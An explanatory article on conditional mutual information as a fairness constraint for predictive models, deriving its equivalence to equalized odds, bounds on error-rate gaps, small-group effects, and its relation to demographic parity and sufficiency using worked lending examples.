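# Conditional Mutual Information as a Fairness Constraint: Making Predictions Independent of a Protected Attribute Given the Label

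## Prediction, protected groups and the measurement of dependence

Conditional mutual information (CMI) is a quantity from information theory, the mathematical study of uncertainty and how much an observation reduces it. As a fairness constraint on models that make predictions about people, it requires that the prediction carry no information about a protected attribute, such as sex or race, among people with the same true outcome. A lender that satisfies the constraint may still approve one group more often than another, but only if the difference comes entirely from the groups' repayment rates. It must approve people who repay at the same rate in every group, and the same applies to people who don't repay.

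A bank might use a statistical model to decide on loan applications. The features, X, are what the bank knows about an applicant, such as income, debts, address and credit history. The label, Y, is the recorded outcome that the model is trained to predict. Here Y = 1 means repayment and Y = 0 means default, but some authors code default as the positive outcome, which changes what true and false positives mean. The protected attribute, Z, is membership of a group on which the prediction should not depend once the label is known. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 lists protected attributes for lenders: race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age.

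The predictor output, U, is whatever the constraint applies to. It can be a hard decision (approve or refuse) or a score, such as the predicted probability of repayment, which the bank turns into a decision with a cut-off. It can also be an internal representation, the list of numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its score. The formulas are the same in each case, but the guarantees differ.

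Any claim about fairness given the label Y depends on how Y is defined. The textbook chapter *Classification* uses US credit data from 2003 on 174,047 people, and points out that "default" has no single definition. The Federal Reserve, which published the data, recorded instead whether a person had fallen 90 days or more behind on an account, or had acquired a public record item or a new collection account.

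### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Leaving Z out of a model's inputs does not ensure that its predictions are independent of Z, because other features can reveal it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and dismiss it because of redundant encodings, which are ways of predicting the protected attribute from other features. Where people of one race live in one district, for example, an address reveals race. Features that are only weakly correlated with Z can also reveal it in combination. *Classification* gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which at the time of writing had a small correlation with being female in the United States. A browsing history with many such weak signals identifies a person's gender fairly well. A model trained without Z can therefore reconstruct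 it from the remaining features and compute practically the same function as one trained with Z.

An early study of the effect of removing gender from a model's inputs used the Adult data, census records in which the task is to predict whether a person has a high income. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima et al., 2012) cites the results, which come from earlier work by Calders and Verwer. In the data, the share of men with a high income exceeded the share of women by 0.19. A naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model, widened this gap to 0.34 in its predictions when gender was an input and to 0.28 when it was not. Kamishima and colleagues also ran logistic regression on the same data, and removing gender reduced the gap only from 0.189 to 0.184. These gaps do not account for the label, so even a perfectly accurate model would have a gap of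 0.19. This is one reason to use a measure that compares only people with the same Y.

In some newer applications, the protected attribute cannot be deleted. In *MIFair*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on photographs of faces, where sex is visible in the pixels and not stored in a column that could be dropped. A bank that discards Z altogether also loses the means of checking whether its model depends on Z.

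### Error rates and independence

Suppose the bank has approved or refused 1,000 loan applicants from two groups and later learns whether each one repaid or would have repaid. The figures are invented, and real banks rarely learn this about the people they refuse.

| | Repaid, approved | Repaid, refused | Defaulted, approved | Defaulted, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a (600 people) | 432 | 48 | 36 | 84 |
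| Group b (400 people) | 168 | 72 | 32 | 128 |

The true positive rate, P(U=1 | Y=1), is the share of repayers whom the bank approves. It is 432 out of 480, or 0.90, in group a and 168 out of 240, or 0.70, in group b. The false positive rate, P(U=1 | Y=0), is the share of defaulters whom the bank approves. It is 0.30 in group a and 0.20 in group b.

Two variables are independent when knowing one does not change the probabilities of the other. For the decision and the group, this means P(u,z) = P(u)P(z) for every combination of values. It fails here, since the bank approves 78 per cent of group a and 50 per cent of group b. Conditional independence given Y is the same requirement within each value of the label:

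P(u,z | y) = P(u | y) P(z | y) for every u, z and y.

If we know whether an applicant repaid, learning the applicant's group should not improve our guess of the bank's decision. This requirement also fails, because 0.90 and 0.70 differ.

### From entropy to conditional mutual information

Independence either holds or does not, so a bank that wants to train a model whose predictions depend less on a protected attribute needs a measure that falls as the dependence shrinks. Information theory defines such a measure using entropy. All logarithms here are natural, so entropy is measured in nats. A fair coin toss, for example, has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

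Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is before anyone observes it:

H(Z) = −Σ P(z) ln P(z).

The entropy of group membership, H(Z), is 0.673 nats for a random applicant in the table. Conditional entropy, H(Z|Y), is the average uncertainty about Z that remains after seeing Y. To compute it, we take the entropy of Z separately among repayers and defaulters and average the two, weighted by class size, which gives 0.650 nats. Knowing whether an applicant repaid therefore slightly reduces uncertainty about their group, because the two groups repay at different rates.

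The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution, P, lies from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) ln [P(v)/Q(v)],

where v runs over the possible values. It is never negative and equals zero only when the distributions coincide. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, since D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) generally differ. The bank approves 70 per cent of the repayers in group b but 83.3 per cent of all repayers, and the divergence of the group's distribution from the general one is 0.054 nats.

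Mutual information is the divergence between the joint distribution that two variables actually have and the one they would have if they were independent:

I(U;Z) = Σ P(u,z) ln [P(u,z) / (P(u)P(z))] = H(Z) − H(Z|U).

The right-hand form measures how much seeing the decision reduces uncertainty about the group. For the bank's decisions, the reduction is 0.042 nats.

CMI carries out the same calculation inside each label class and averages the results:

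I(U;Z|Y) = Σ P(y) Σ P(u,z|y) ln [P(u,z|y) / (P(u|y)P(z|y))] = H(Z|Y) − H(Z|U,Y).

Conditional mutual information (CMI) measures how much the decision reveals about the group to someone who already knows the label. The mutual information is 0.0302 nats among the bank's repayers and 0.0066 among its defaulters. Weighted by the shares of the two classes, 0.72 and 0.28, these give a CMI of 0.0236 nats, which is under 4 per cent of the 0.650 nats of uncertainty that the decision could have removed. Small values in nats can still go with differences that applicants would certainly notice. This bank turns away 10 per cent of good payers in one group and 30 per cent in the other.

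CMI is zero exactly when U and Z are independent given Y. When U is a hard decision and Y is a yes-or-no label, this condition is equalized odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups.

### Two rules for handling information

The chain rule splits what the output reveals about label and group together into what it reveals about the label and what it then adds about the group:

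I(U;(Y,Z)) = I(U;Y) + I(U;Z|Y).

In the bank's case, the 0.180 nats divide into 0.156 about repayment and 0.024 about group membership. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) uses the first term on the right to measure a predictor's usefulness and the second to measure its unfairness, so for a given total, more unfairness means less usefulness.

The data-processing inequality states that no computation on a variable can add information about something else. If the model computes U from X alone, perhaps with some unrelated randomness, then

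I(U;Z) ≤ I(X;Z) and I(U;Z|Y) ≤ I(X;Z|Y).

After Z is removed from the inputs, the predictions can contain at most as much information about Z as the remaining features do. This limit is zero only if those features contain no information about Z, so removing Z may not make the predictions independent of it.

The inequality also implies that if a score has zero CMI, so does every decision the bank derives from the score alone, whatever cut-off it uses. This guarantee no longer holds if the cut-off varies with the applicant's group, because the decision then uses Z directly.

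### Constraint or penalty, and when to intervene

There are two ways to put CMI into the training of a model. A constraint fixes the amount of dependence in advance: find the predictor with the smallest prediction error among those with I(U;Z|Y) = 0, or, more leniently, with I(U;Z|Y) ≤ C for some tolerance C. A penalty adds the dependence to the quantity that training minimises:

prediction loss + λ I(U;Z|Y).

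The penalty weight λ sets how much extra loss is acceptable for each nat of CMI removed. If the loss is the usual log-loss, also measured in nats, then at λ = 5 eliminating the 0.0236 nats of CMI in the bank's decisions justifies up to 0.118 nats of extra loss. With λ = 0, training does not take the groups into account.

The penalised and constrained formulations are closely related. Suppose that training with some λ finds the true minimum and leaves a CMI of c. No available predictor with a CMI of c or less can then have a lower loss, because its total would also be lower, so the result also solves the constrained problem with C = c. The reverse does not always hold, because if the curve of lowest achievable loss against CMI is not convex, some points on it cannot be reached with any λ. The difference matters in practice to regulators and auditors because a bank can promise a tolerance C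 beforehand, whereas with a penalty it has to train the model, measure the CMI and try another λ if the result is too high. Ghassami, Khodadadian and Kiyavash (2018), in *Fairness in Supervised Learning*, state their problem with a tolerance and then solve it with weights, which is common practice because penalties are easier to optimise.

A penalty acts during training, but the bank could also intervene before or after it. Before training, it can transform the features so that they carry no information about Z given Y; by the data-processing inequality, any model that uses only the transformed features then satisfies the constraint. After training, it can adjust the model's decisions, as Hardt and colleagues do by choosing cut-offs for each group, with some randomisation where necessary. This needs no retraining and works even when nobody can inspect the model, but the bank must know each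 applicant's group when it makes the decision and openly apply different cut-offs, which many people object to. According to *Classification*, intervening during training can preserve the most accuracy, since the model adapts to the requirement as it learns, but it requires access to the raw data and the training code.

### The prejudice remover and what followed

Kamishima and colleagues' method of 2012, the prejudice remover, is an early penalty of this type, though with the unconditional I(U;Z) in place of CMI. They fitted a logistic regression with separate coefficients for each group. To estimate the penalty they averaged the model's predicted probabilities, once within each group and once over everybody, and compared the averages:

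Σ_i Σ_u P(u | x_i, z_i) ln [P̂(u | z_i) / P̂(u)],

where i runs over the people in the training data and P̂ stands for the averages. The sum grows when average predictions differ between groups.

On 16,281 records from the Adult data, the method reduced the gap between men and women but also lowered accuracy. Without gender among the inputs, ordinary logistic regression had an accuracy of 0.850 and a gap of 0.184. A penalty weight of 5 reduced the gap to 0.143 and accuracy to 0.842; a weight of 15 gave 0.050 and 0.801. A weight of 30 nearly eliminated the gap, at 0.010, but accuracy fell to 0.769, only slightly better than predicting a low income for everyone, which would have been right about 76 per cent of the time. Calders and Verwer's modified naive Bayes classifier did better, eliminating the gap with an accuracy of 0.813. Kamishima and colleagues also found that on synthetic data large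 weights made the results unstable, because the objective has many local minima. The method remains in use. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) describes a version in AIF360, an open-source toolkit, that handles only logistic regression and a binary protected attribute.

Researchers in educational testing proposed several statistical criteria of fairness in the 1960s and 1970s, beginning with Anne Cleary's work on whether the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades equally well for Black and white students. In machine learning, the prejudice remover of 2012 was designed to promote demographic parity, the independence of U and Z without regard to the label. Hardt, Price and Srebro objected in 2016 that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in their outcomes, and proposed equalized odds instead. Their method adjusted models after training and did not use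 information theory. In 2018, Ghassami and colleagues wrote equalized odds as I(U;Z|Y) = 0 and built this condition into the learning of a compressed representation.

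## How zero conditional mutual information expresses equalized odds

A CMI of zero is equivalent to equalized odds, and the proof needs only one inequality about logarithms. The proof covers only a CMI of exactly zero, but training usually stops at a small positive value. The guarantee at such a value depends heavily on group sizes.

### The proof

Collecting the terms of CMI by label gives an average of divergences:

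I(U;Z|Y) = Σ_y P(y) D( P(u,z|y) ‖ P(u|y)P(z|y) ).

Each divergence is the mutual information between decision and group among people with label y.

No divergence can be negative. For every positive number t, ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Put t = Q(v)/P(v) and sum over the values v that have positive probability under P:

−D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) ln [Q(v)/P(v)] ≤ Σ P(v) [Q(v)/P(v) − 1] = Σ Q(v) − 1 ≤ 0.

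So D(P‖Q) ≥ 0. If it equals zero, both inequalities must be equalities. Equality in the first gives Q(v) = P(v) wherever P(v) is positive, and equality in the second means Q is zero everywhere else, so P and Q are the same distribution.

CMI is therefore an average of nonnegative numbers, so it is zero only if every number with positive weight is zero. Then P(u,z|y) = P(u|y)P(z|y) for every label with positive probability, which is the definition of independence given Y. Conversely, if U and Z are independent given Y, every ratio inside a logarithm equals 1 and the sum is zero. Xu gives the same argument for continuous variables, with integrals in place of sums. Independence then holds for all labels except possibly a set of probability zero.

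Since P(u,z|y) = P(z|y)P(u|y,z), the same quantity can also be written group by group:

I(U;Z|Y) = Σ_y P(y) Σ_z P(z|y) D( P(u|y,z) ‖ P(u|y) ).

Here each divergence compares the outputs one group receives with the outputs everyone with the same label receives. This form makes it easier to work out what a given CMI value implies for a particular group.

### Equal error rates

If U is a hard decision with two values, the share of people the bank approves in a group fully describes U's distribution in that group. Zero CMI then requires this share to be the same in every group among people with Y = 1, and also the same in every group among people with Y = 0, which is the definition of equalized odds.

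The proof holds for any number of groups and labels, as does the definition that Ghassami and colleagues use. If the labels are several grades of credit risk, for example, equalized odds requires that people with the same true grade receive each predicted grade at the same rate in every group.

Equal opportunity requires I(U;Z|Y=1) = 0, a condition only on people with Y = 1. Monnier and colleagues define it this way and call the corresponding condition for Y = 0 predictive equality.

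Zero CMI does not indicate whether a predictor is accurate. A perfect predictor has zero CMI because U does not vary among people with the same label, but a bank's decisions also have zero CMI if it approves everyone or tosses a coin for each applicant.

A second invented bank illustrates the calculation. It has 1,000 applicants, half of whom repay. Each of the two groups makes up half of the repayers and half of the defaulters.

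| | Repaid, approved | Repaid, refused | Defaulted, approved | Defaulted, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a (500 people) | 200 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Group b (500 people) | 150 | 100 | 25 | 225 |

The true positive rates are 0.8 and 0.6, and the false positive rates are 0.2 and 0.1. Among all repayers the approval rate is 0.7, so the two divergences for Y = 1 are

- group a: 0.8 ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) = 0.0257 nats
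- group b: 0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.0226 nats

Their average is 0.0242 nats. Among defaulters the overall approval rate is 0.15, and the same calculation gives 0.0090 and 0.0109, which average 0.0100. The labels are equally common, so the CMI is the average of 0.0242 and 0.0100, or about 0.017 nats. If the bank raised its approval rate for repayers in group b to 0.8, it would satisfy equal opportunity, but the gap among defaulters would still leave a CMI of 0.005 nats.

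### Decisions, scores and representations

The strength of the guarantee depends on what U is. It is strongest when U is a representation, because any classifier built on a representation with zero CMI satisfies equalized odds, as Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2020) note in *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness*. This follows from the data-processing inequality, and it holds even if whoever produces the representation doesn't know how others will use it. Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025), in *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness With Equalized Odds Constraint*, also place the constraint on a representation, but its designer sees only the features and has no direct access to the label or the protected attribute.

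The guarantee holds only if the decision uses no information about the person besides the fair score. A loan officer who also looks at the applicant's address can bring back the dependence that training removed. Even adding a second score that is fair by itself can bring it back. Suppose one score is a coin toss, and another equals the first for people in group a and its opposite for people in group b. Each score is 50-50 in both groups, so each has zero CMI. Together they identify the group exactly, because they match only for people in group a. A bank that buys scores from two suppliers therefore has to test them together.

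Fair decisions, on the other hand, do not imply a fair score. Suppose that the groups are equally common within each label and that a score takes only four values:

| | People who repaid | People who defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Group a | 0.9 for 80%, 0.4 for 20% | 0.9 for 20%, 0.4 for 80% |
| Group b | 0.6 for 80%, 0.1 for 20% | 0.6 for 20%, 0.1 for 80% |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the bank approves 80 per cent of repayers and 20 per cent of defaulters in both groups, so its decisions have zero CMI. But anyone who sees the score can tell the group, so the score's CMI is 0.693 nats, the maximum for two equal groups. If the bank raises the cut-off to 0.7, it approves nobody in group b. If it uses the score to set interest rates, repayers in group b pay more than repayers in group a.

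Hardt and colleagues describe the difference with ROC curves, which plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves. A score satisfies equalized odds only if all groups are at the same point on the plot at every cut-off. In the table above, the two groups' curves pass through the same points but at different cut-offs. Hardt and colleagues call such curves "matching" rather than "identical". If the bank may choose a cut-off for each group, matching curves are enough for it to make fair decisions without randomisation, but the score itself still violates equalized odds.

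This also happens with real models. Xu trained classifiers on CelebA, a collection of about 203,000 celebrity photographs, using several fairness methods. Some of the methods appeared fair when Xu examined the final hard decisions, but the predicted probabilities still depended on the protected attribute, and the cut-off that turned them into decisions hid this dependence.

Xu's test of the predicted probabilities is weaker than a test of the whole score because it averages the probabilities within each group and label. This amounts to taking U to be a decision drawn at random with the predicted probability. If everyone in group a has a score of 0.5, while half of group b has 0 and the other half 1, the averages are equal, but with a cut-off of 0.6, nobody in group a is approved and half of group b is. A reported CMI is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know whether it refers to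 hard decisions, randomly drawn decisions, full scores or a representation.

### What a small value guarantees

The data-processing inequality also applies when CMI is above zero, so decisions based only on a score have at most that score's CMI. But Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, point out that this does not by itself limit the gap between two groups' approval rates. Researchers had often cited the data-processing inequality to justify penalising mutual information. To limit the gap using CMI, we also need an inequality that relates divergence to differences in probability.

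Pinsker's inequality does this. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between them, or equivalently the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Pinsker's inequality says that

TV(P,Q) ≤ √( D(P‖Q) / 2 ).

Xu uses it to limit what an auditor could detect. Suppose the auditor computes some number h(U) from the output and another number g(Z) from the group, both between −1 and 1, and looks at their covariance among people with label y. This covariance is

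Cov(h,g | y) = Σ h(u) g(z) [ P(u,z|y) − P(u|y)P(z|y) ].

Since h and g never exceed 1 in size, the absolute value of the sum is at most twice the total variation distance between the two distributions in the brackets. By Pinsker's inequality it is then at most √(2 I(U;Z|Y=y)). The average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average, so averaging over the labels gives

Σ_y P(y) |Cov(h,g | y)| ≤ √( 2 I(U;Z|Y) ).

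The right-hand side is 0.185 for the second bank. If the auditor codes approval as +1 and refusal as −1, and codes the two groups as +1 and −1, the covariance between decision and group is 0.2 among repayers and 0.1 among defaulters. The average is 0.15, slightly below the limit.

Xu's theorem as stated covers only tests that average zero within each label, which is too narrow to be useful for a yes-or-no decision. Unless the bank approves repayers and defaulters at the same overall rate, the only test that qualifies is the one that always returns zero. But the proof works without this restriction. If we read the left-hand side as a conditional covariance, as above, the bound holds for every bounded test.

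Small mutual information does not guarantee small correlation. Xu's counterexample uses two identical variables that take one of their values with a small probability ε. Their correlation is always 1, but their mutual information is about ε|ln ε|, which approaches zero as ε does. Suppose a group makes up 1 per cent of repayers (ε = 0.01), and a lender refuses every member of the group and approves every other repayer. Among repayers, the lender's decisions would reveal group membership perfectly, but the mutual information between decision and group would be only 0.056 nats.

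### From nats to gaps in error rates

Regulators and applicants are more likely to ask about differences in error rates than about covariances. With two groups, the bound on these differences follows from Pinsker's inequality in a few lines. Among people with label y, let p0 and p1 be the shares of the two groups and r0 and r1 their approval rates, and let Δ be the gap |r0 − r1|. The overall approval rate is

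r = p0 r0 + p1 r1.

Group 0 therefore differs from the overall rate by p1Δ, and group 1 by p0Δ. For a yes-or-no decision these differences are also the total variation distances, so by Pinsker's inequality the divergences of the two groups are at least 2(p1Δ)² and 2(p0Δ)². Weighting them by the groups' shares gives

I(U;Z|Y=y) ≥ 2Δ²(p0 p1² + p1 p0²) = 2 p0 p1 Δ²,

because p0 + p1 = 1. This label contributes P(y) I(U;Z|Y=y) to the CMI, and the contributions of the other labels cannot be negative. Hence

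Δ ≤ √( I(U;Z|Y) / (2 P(y) p0 p1) ).

The second bank has a CMI of 0.017 nats, P(y) = 0.5 and p0 p1 = 0.25, so neither gap can exceed 0.26. The actual gaps are 0.20 and 0.10. Bounding each gap with its own label's value, 0.0242 or 0.0100, lowers the limits to 0.22 and 0.14.

The guaranteed limit on each gap shrinks slowly as the CMI falls, because it scales with the square root of the CMI. This bank would have to reduce its CMI to 0.0006 nats to guarantee that neither gap exceeds 0.05, and to 0.000025 nats to guarantee that neither exceeds 0.01.

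The bound also covers any decision made from a score or representation alone, since such a decision cannot have a larger CMI than its input. Gupta and colleagues prove a similar result for representations and demographic parity, which also applies within a label if we treat the people with that label as the whole population. Their limit is looser because it omits the factor of one half in the total variation distance. For two equal groups and 0.0242 nats, it allows a gap of about 0.44, compared with 0.22 from the derivation above.

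With more than two groups, Gupta and colleagues' limit depends on the smallest group's share. The argument from Pinsker's inequality also extends to any two groups i and j, with p_i p_j/(p_i + p_j) in place of p0 p1. Both guarantees for a pair of groups weaken as either group becomes rarer.

When gaps are small, a simple approximation shows what determines the value of the mutual information:

I(U;Z|Y=y) ≈ p0 p1 Δ² / (2 r(1 − r)).

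For the second bank, the approximation gives 0.0238 and 0.0098 nats, close to the exact values of 0.0242 and 0.0100. The right-hand side is half of a chi-squared measure of dependence. Zamani and colleagues use a similar approximation when the permitted dependence is small. It turns their design problem into a quadratic program, which has closed-form solutions under certain conditions.

### Small groups

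The product p0 p1 is 0.25 when the groups are equally common and 0.0099 when one group makes up 1 per cent of the people with label y. Suppose the second bank's approval rates for repayers stay at 0.8 and 0.6, but group b now makes up only 1 per cent of repayers. The overall approval rate for repayers becomes 0.798, almost the same as group a's rate, so group a's divergence falls almost to zero. Group b's divergence rises to 0.102 nats, but it counts for only 1 per cent of the average. The mutual information among repayers therefore falls from 0.024 to 0.001 nats, even though creditworthy people in group b are no better off than before.

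If the bank refused every creditworthy applicant in the small group and approved 80 per cent of those in the large one, the mutual information among repayers would be 0.016 nats. Approval rates of 80 and 60 per cent in two groups of equal size give 0.024 nats, so a training procedure that minimises CMI would penalise the smaller disparity more heavily.

The guarantee weakens in the same way when one group is small. If the labels are equally common, a CMI of 0.001 nats limits the gap to 0.06 between groups of equal size, but allows a gap of up to 0.32 for a group that makes up 1 per cent of repayers. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 for the small group requires a CMI about 25 times smaller than for groups of equal size.

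Monnier and colleagues' experiments on the Adult census income data show that low mutual information can accompany large gaps between groups. They formed eight groups from sex, race and relationship status, ranging from 48 per cent of the data down to 2 per cent. Before they applied any penalty, the mutual information between prediction and group among people with high incomes was only 0.0029, yet some pairs of groups had true positive rates more than 0.2 apart. They needed a penalty weight of about 13 to bring every pair within 0.2. A weight of about 0.16 was enough for demographic parity, which uses the whole data set rather than only the quarter with high incomes. The groups that included non-white people remained the hardest to correct, and Monnier and colleagues attribute this to the penalty having few examples from which to estimate their rates.

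Other measures that average over people have a similar weakness. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show that the average covariance between score and group among people with the same outcome equals a sum of the score gaps between groups at each outcome, each multiplied by P(y) p0 p1, the same factor that appears in the bound above. A gap therefore counts for little at an outcome where one group is nearly absent. In their measure, a gap favouring one group among repayers can also cancel a gap favouring the other among defaulters. This cannot happen with CMI, because none of its terms is negative.

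Requiring a CMI of exactly zero gives a group of ten people the same protection as a group of ten thousand. Hardt and colleagues say that equalized odds penalizes models that perform well only on the majority, and this is true of the exact condition. If the bank accepts a CMI above zero, the protection becomes unequal.

### Reweighting labels and groups

One remedy is to change the weights in the average. Monnier and colleagues measure departures from equalized odds by

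λ0 I(U;Z|Y=0) + λ1 I(U;Z|Y=1),

where λ0 and λ1 can be any positive numbers. CMI is the special case in which they equal P(Y=0) and P(Y=1). Free weights help when one label is rare. In fraud detection, for example, perhaps 1 per cent of transactions are fraudulent. A gap of 0.8 to 0.6 in how often the system catches fraud in two equal groups would then add only 0.00024 nats to the CMI. With both weights set to one half, it adds 0.012. Any positive weights leave the exact condition unchanged, since the sum is still zero only when both of its terms are.

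Weights on the labels do nothing for a group that is rare within a label. For that we have to replace the groups' actual shares, P(z|y), with equal ones. Each of k groups then receives a weight of 1/k, and the comparison is with the plain average of the groups' distributions instead of the distribution among all people with that label. As long as every group occurs within every label, the reweighted quantity is also zero exactly when separation holds. With two groups, if J is its value for label y, the bound becomes

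Δ ≤ √(2J),

which no longer depends on the groups' sizes. A gap of 0.8 to 0.6 gives J = 0.024 nats whether the second group makes up 50 per cent of repayers or 1 per cent.

The choice between the two versions depends partly on what one wants to measure. Ordinary CMI measures how much the decision reveals about a typical applicant, whereas the reweighted version gives a disparity the same weight however many people it affects. Someone who wants to protect small minorities therefore has good reason to prefer the reweighted version.

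But reweighting also magnifies chance variation. Among 2,000 repayers, a 1 per cent group has 20 members. If their true approval rate is 0.8, the observed rate has a standard error of 0.09, so a fair model will often appear to have a gap of 0.1. Weighting the groups equally makes the penalty highly sensitive to these chance gaps. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) examines the difference between a model's fairness on its training data and on new data. Its theory implies that group imbalance affects this difference, and its experiments support this. A heavily weighted rare group therefore needs a separate check on people the model has not seen, and preferably more data.

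Another approach keeps the fairness measure unchanged and reweights the prediction loss. FairDRO, for example, adapts the weights during training so that groups with high losses count more. Xu warns that methods that reweight or otherwise alter the training distribution can be unstable or reduce accuracy. If the main concern is the worst-treated group, the most direct solution may be to constrain the largest gap. Elzayn and Goldin point out that a regulator who cares about the maximum imbalance can include it in the objective.

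### Comparing values across tasks

A CMI of 0.01 nats can be a serious disparity in one application and a minor one in another, even when the groups are equally common. The approximation above has r(1 − r) in its denominator, so a gap of a given size produces more mutual information when approval rates are close to 0 or 1. Between two equal groups, a gap of ten percentage points gives

- 0.005 nats for rates of 0.55 and 0.45
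- 0.010 nats for rates of 0.20 and 0.10
- 0.036 nats for rates of 0.10 and 0

The highest possible CMI also varies, because CMI cannot exceed H(Z|Y), which is 0.693 nats for two equal groups and 2.08 nats for eight. A representation usually has a higher CMI than a yes-or-no decision based on it. Some papers measure information in bits, which makes every number 1.44 times as large.

Monnier and colleagues suggest dividing by the entropy of the output, which gives I(U;Z|Y=y)/H(U|Y=y) for label y. This puts values on a scale from 0 to 1, but the value still falls sharply when one group is small. For a gap of 0.8 to 0.6 among repayers, it is 0.040 when the groups are equal in size and 0.002 when one of them makes up 1 per cent. Dividing by the entropy of the group, H(Z|Y=y), reduces the fall, giving 0.035 and 0.018. The second denominator would therefore be more informative for comparing data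 sets with different group sizes, though it still understates the gap when one group is small.

Monnier and colleagues warn that raw values for different fairness criteria are generally not comparable, but they still compare some. Their unpenalised model has a mutual information of 0.0037 for demographic parity and 0.0019 for equal accuracy across groups, and they conclude that it is less biased by the second criterion. The ordinary gaps between groups support this conclusion, but the two raw values alone would not establish it.

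Even within one task, the model with the lower mutual information can have the larger gaps. Monnier and colleagues compared their method with one that penalises differences in approval rates directly, on the Adult data with 20 groups and demographic parity as the target. Near the strongest setting, their method had the lower mutual information, 0.0045 against 0.0054, but its groups' deviations from the overall approval rate added up to 0.191, against 0.081 for the other method. These figures need some caution because, at a weaker setting, the same comparison lists a deviation sum of only 0.021 and a mutual information of 0.32, which no single set of yes-or-no decisions can produce together. Still, we would expect the two measures to disagree, since mutual information weights each group by its size and the sum of deviations counts all groups equally. An audit that reports each group's error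 rates and size alongside the CMI lets readers see which groups' gaps carry little weight in the average.

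## How the constraint differs from demographic parity and calibration

Most statistical definitions of fairness for predictions are versions of one of three independence conditions on the output U, the label Y and the protected attribute Z:

- demographic parity: I(U;Z) = 0
- separation: I(U;Z|Y) = 0
- sufficiency: I(Y;Z|U) = 0

Separation compares predictions among people with the same outcome, while sufficiency compares outcomes among people with the same prediction. If U is a hard decision on loans, sufficiency requires approved applicants to repay at the same rate in every group, and likewise for refused applicants. The repayment rate among approved applicants is the bank's precision, and many authors call equal precision alone predictive parity. The quantity in the third line is also a conditional mutual information, but "CMI" by itself still means I(U;Z|Y).

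If U is a score, sufficiency means that applicants with the same score repay at the same rate whatever their group. Calibration within groups adds that the score must equal this rate, so that in each group 70 per cent of the people with a score of 0.7 repay. A bank whose score satisfies sufficiency only needs to replace each value with the repayment rate of the people who receive it to achieve calibration.

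Unlike separation, sufficiency does not always carry over from a score to the decisions based on it. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a well-calibrated score can still give unequal precision at a particular cut-off. Suppose everyone above a cut-off of 0.5 has a score of 0.9 in group a and 0.6 in group b. Even if both scores are calibrated, precision is 0.9 in group a and 0.6 in group b.

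### An identity linking the three criteria

The chain rule gives two ways to add up what the output and the label together reveal about the group. We can start with the label and add what the output contributes, or start with the output and add what the label contributes:

I(Z;(U,Y)) = I(Y;Z) + I(U;Z|Y)

I(Z;(U,Y)) = I(U;Z) + I(Y;Z|U)

The left-hand sides are the same, so

I(Y;Z) + I(U;Z|Y) = I(U;Z) + I(Y;Z|U).

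*Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* (Benger and Ligett, 2025) uses this argument. Three of the four terms measure violations of the three criteria. The fourth, I(Y;Z), depends only on the data, not on the model. *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria* (Hertweck and Räz, 2022) calls it the "legacy" term. For a yes-or-no label, it is zero exactly when the share of people with Y = 1, called the base rate, is the same in every group.

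Since no term is negative, the identity shows what is left over when one of the criteria holds:

- Under separation, I(U;Z) + I(Y;Z|U) = I(Y;Z). The violations of the other two criteria always add up to the legacy term.
- Under demographic parity, I(Y;Z|U) = I(Y;Z) + I(U;Z|Y). The violation of sufficiency is at least as large as the legacy term.
- Under sufficiency, I(U;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(U;Z|Y). The predictions reveal at least as much about the group as the labels do.

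If separation holds together with either demographic parity or sufficiency, the violation of the other equals the whole legacy term. If demographic parity and sufficiency both hold, I(Y;Z) + I(U;Z|Y) must be zero, so the label has to be independent of the group. Demographic parity and sufficiency are therefore incompatible whenever the groups differ in their outcomes, for any number of labels and groups. The identity alone does not show whether separation can hold together with either of them.

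### A lender that satisfies separation

Suppose a bank has 500 applicants in each of two groups, with base rates of 0.6 and 0.3. It approves 80 per cent of repayers and 10 per cent of defaulters in both groups, so its decisions have zero CMI.

| | Repaid, approved | Repaid, refused | Defaulted, approved | Defaulted, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 240 | 60 | 20 | 180 |
| Group b | 120 | 30 | 35 | 315 |

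The bank approves 52 per cent of group a and 31 per cent of group b, which violates demographic parity. Its precision is 240/260, or 0.92, in group a and 120/155, or 0.77, in group b, which violates sufficiency. Among refused applicants, 25 per cent of those in group a would have repaid, compared with 9 per cent in group b.

The legacy term of 0.0462 nats divides almost equally into 0.0229 nats for I(U;Z), the violation of demographic parity, and 0.0233 nats for I(Y;Z|U), the violation of sufficiency. A more accurate bank that still satisfied separation would change this split. The whole term would be a violation of demographic parity if the decisions were perfect, and a violation of sufficiency if they were coin tosses.

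The bank could meet either of the other criteria only by giving up separation. If it keeps its decisions for group a unchanged, demographic parity requires it to approve 260 people in group b, where only 150 repay. Even if it approved all 150 who repay, it would also have to approve 110 of the 350 defaulters, or 31 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in group a.

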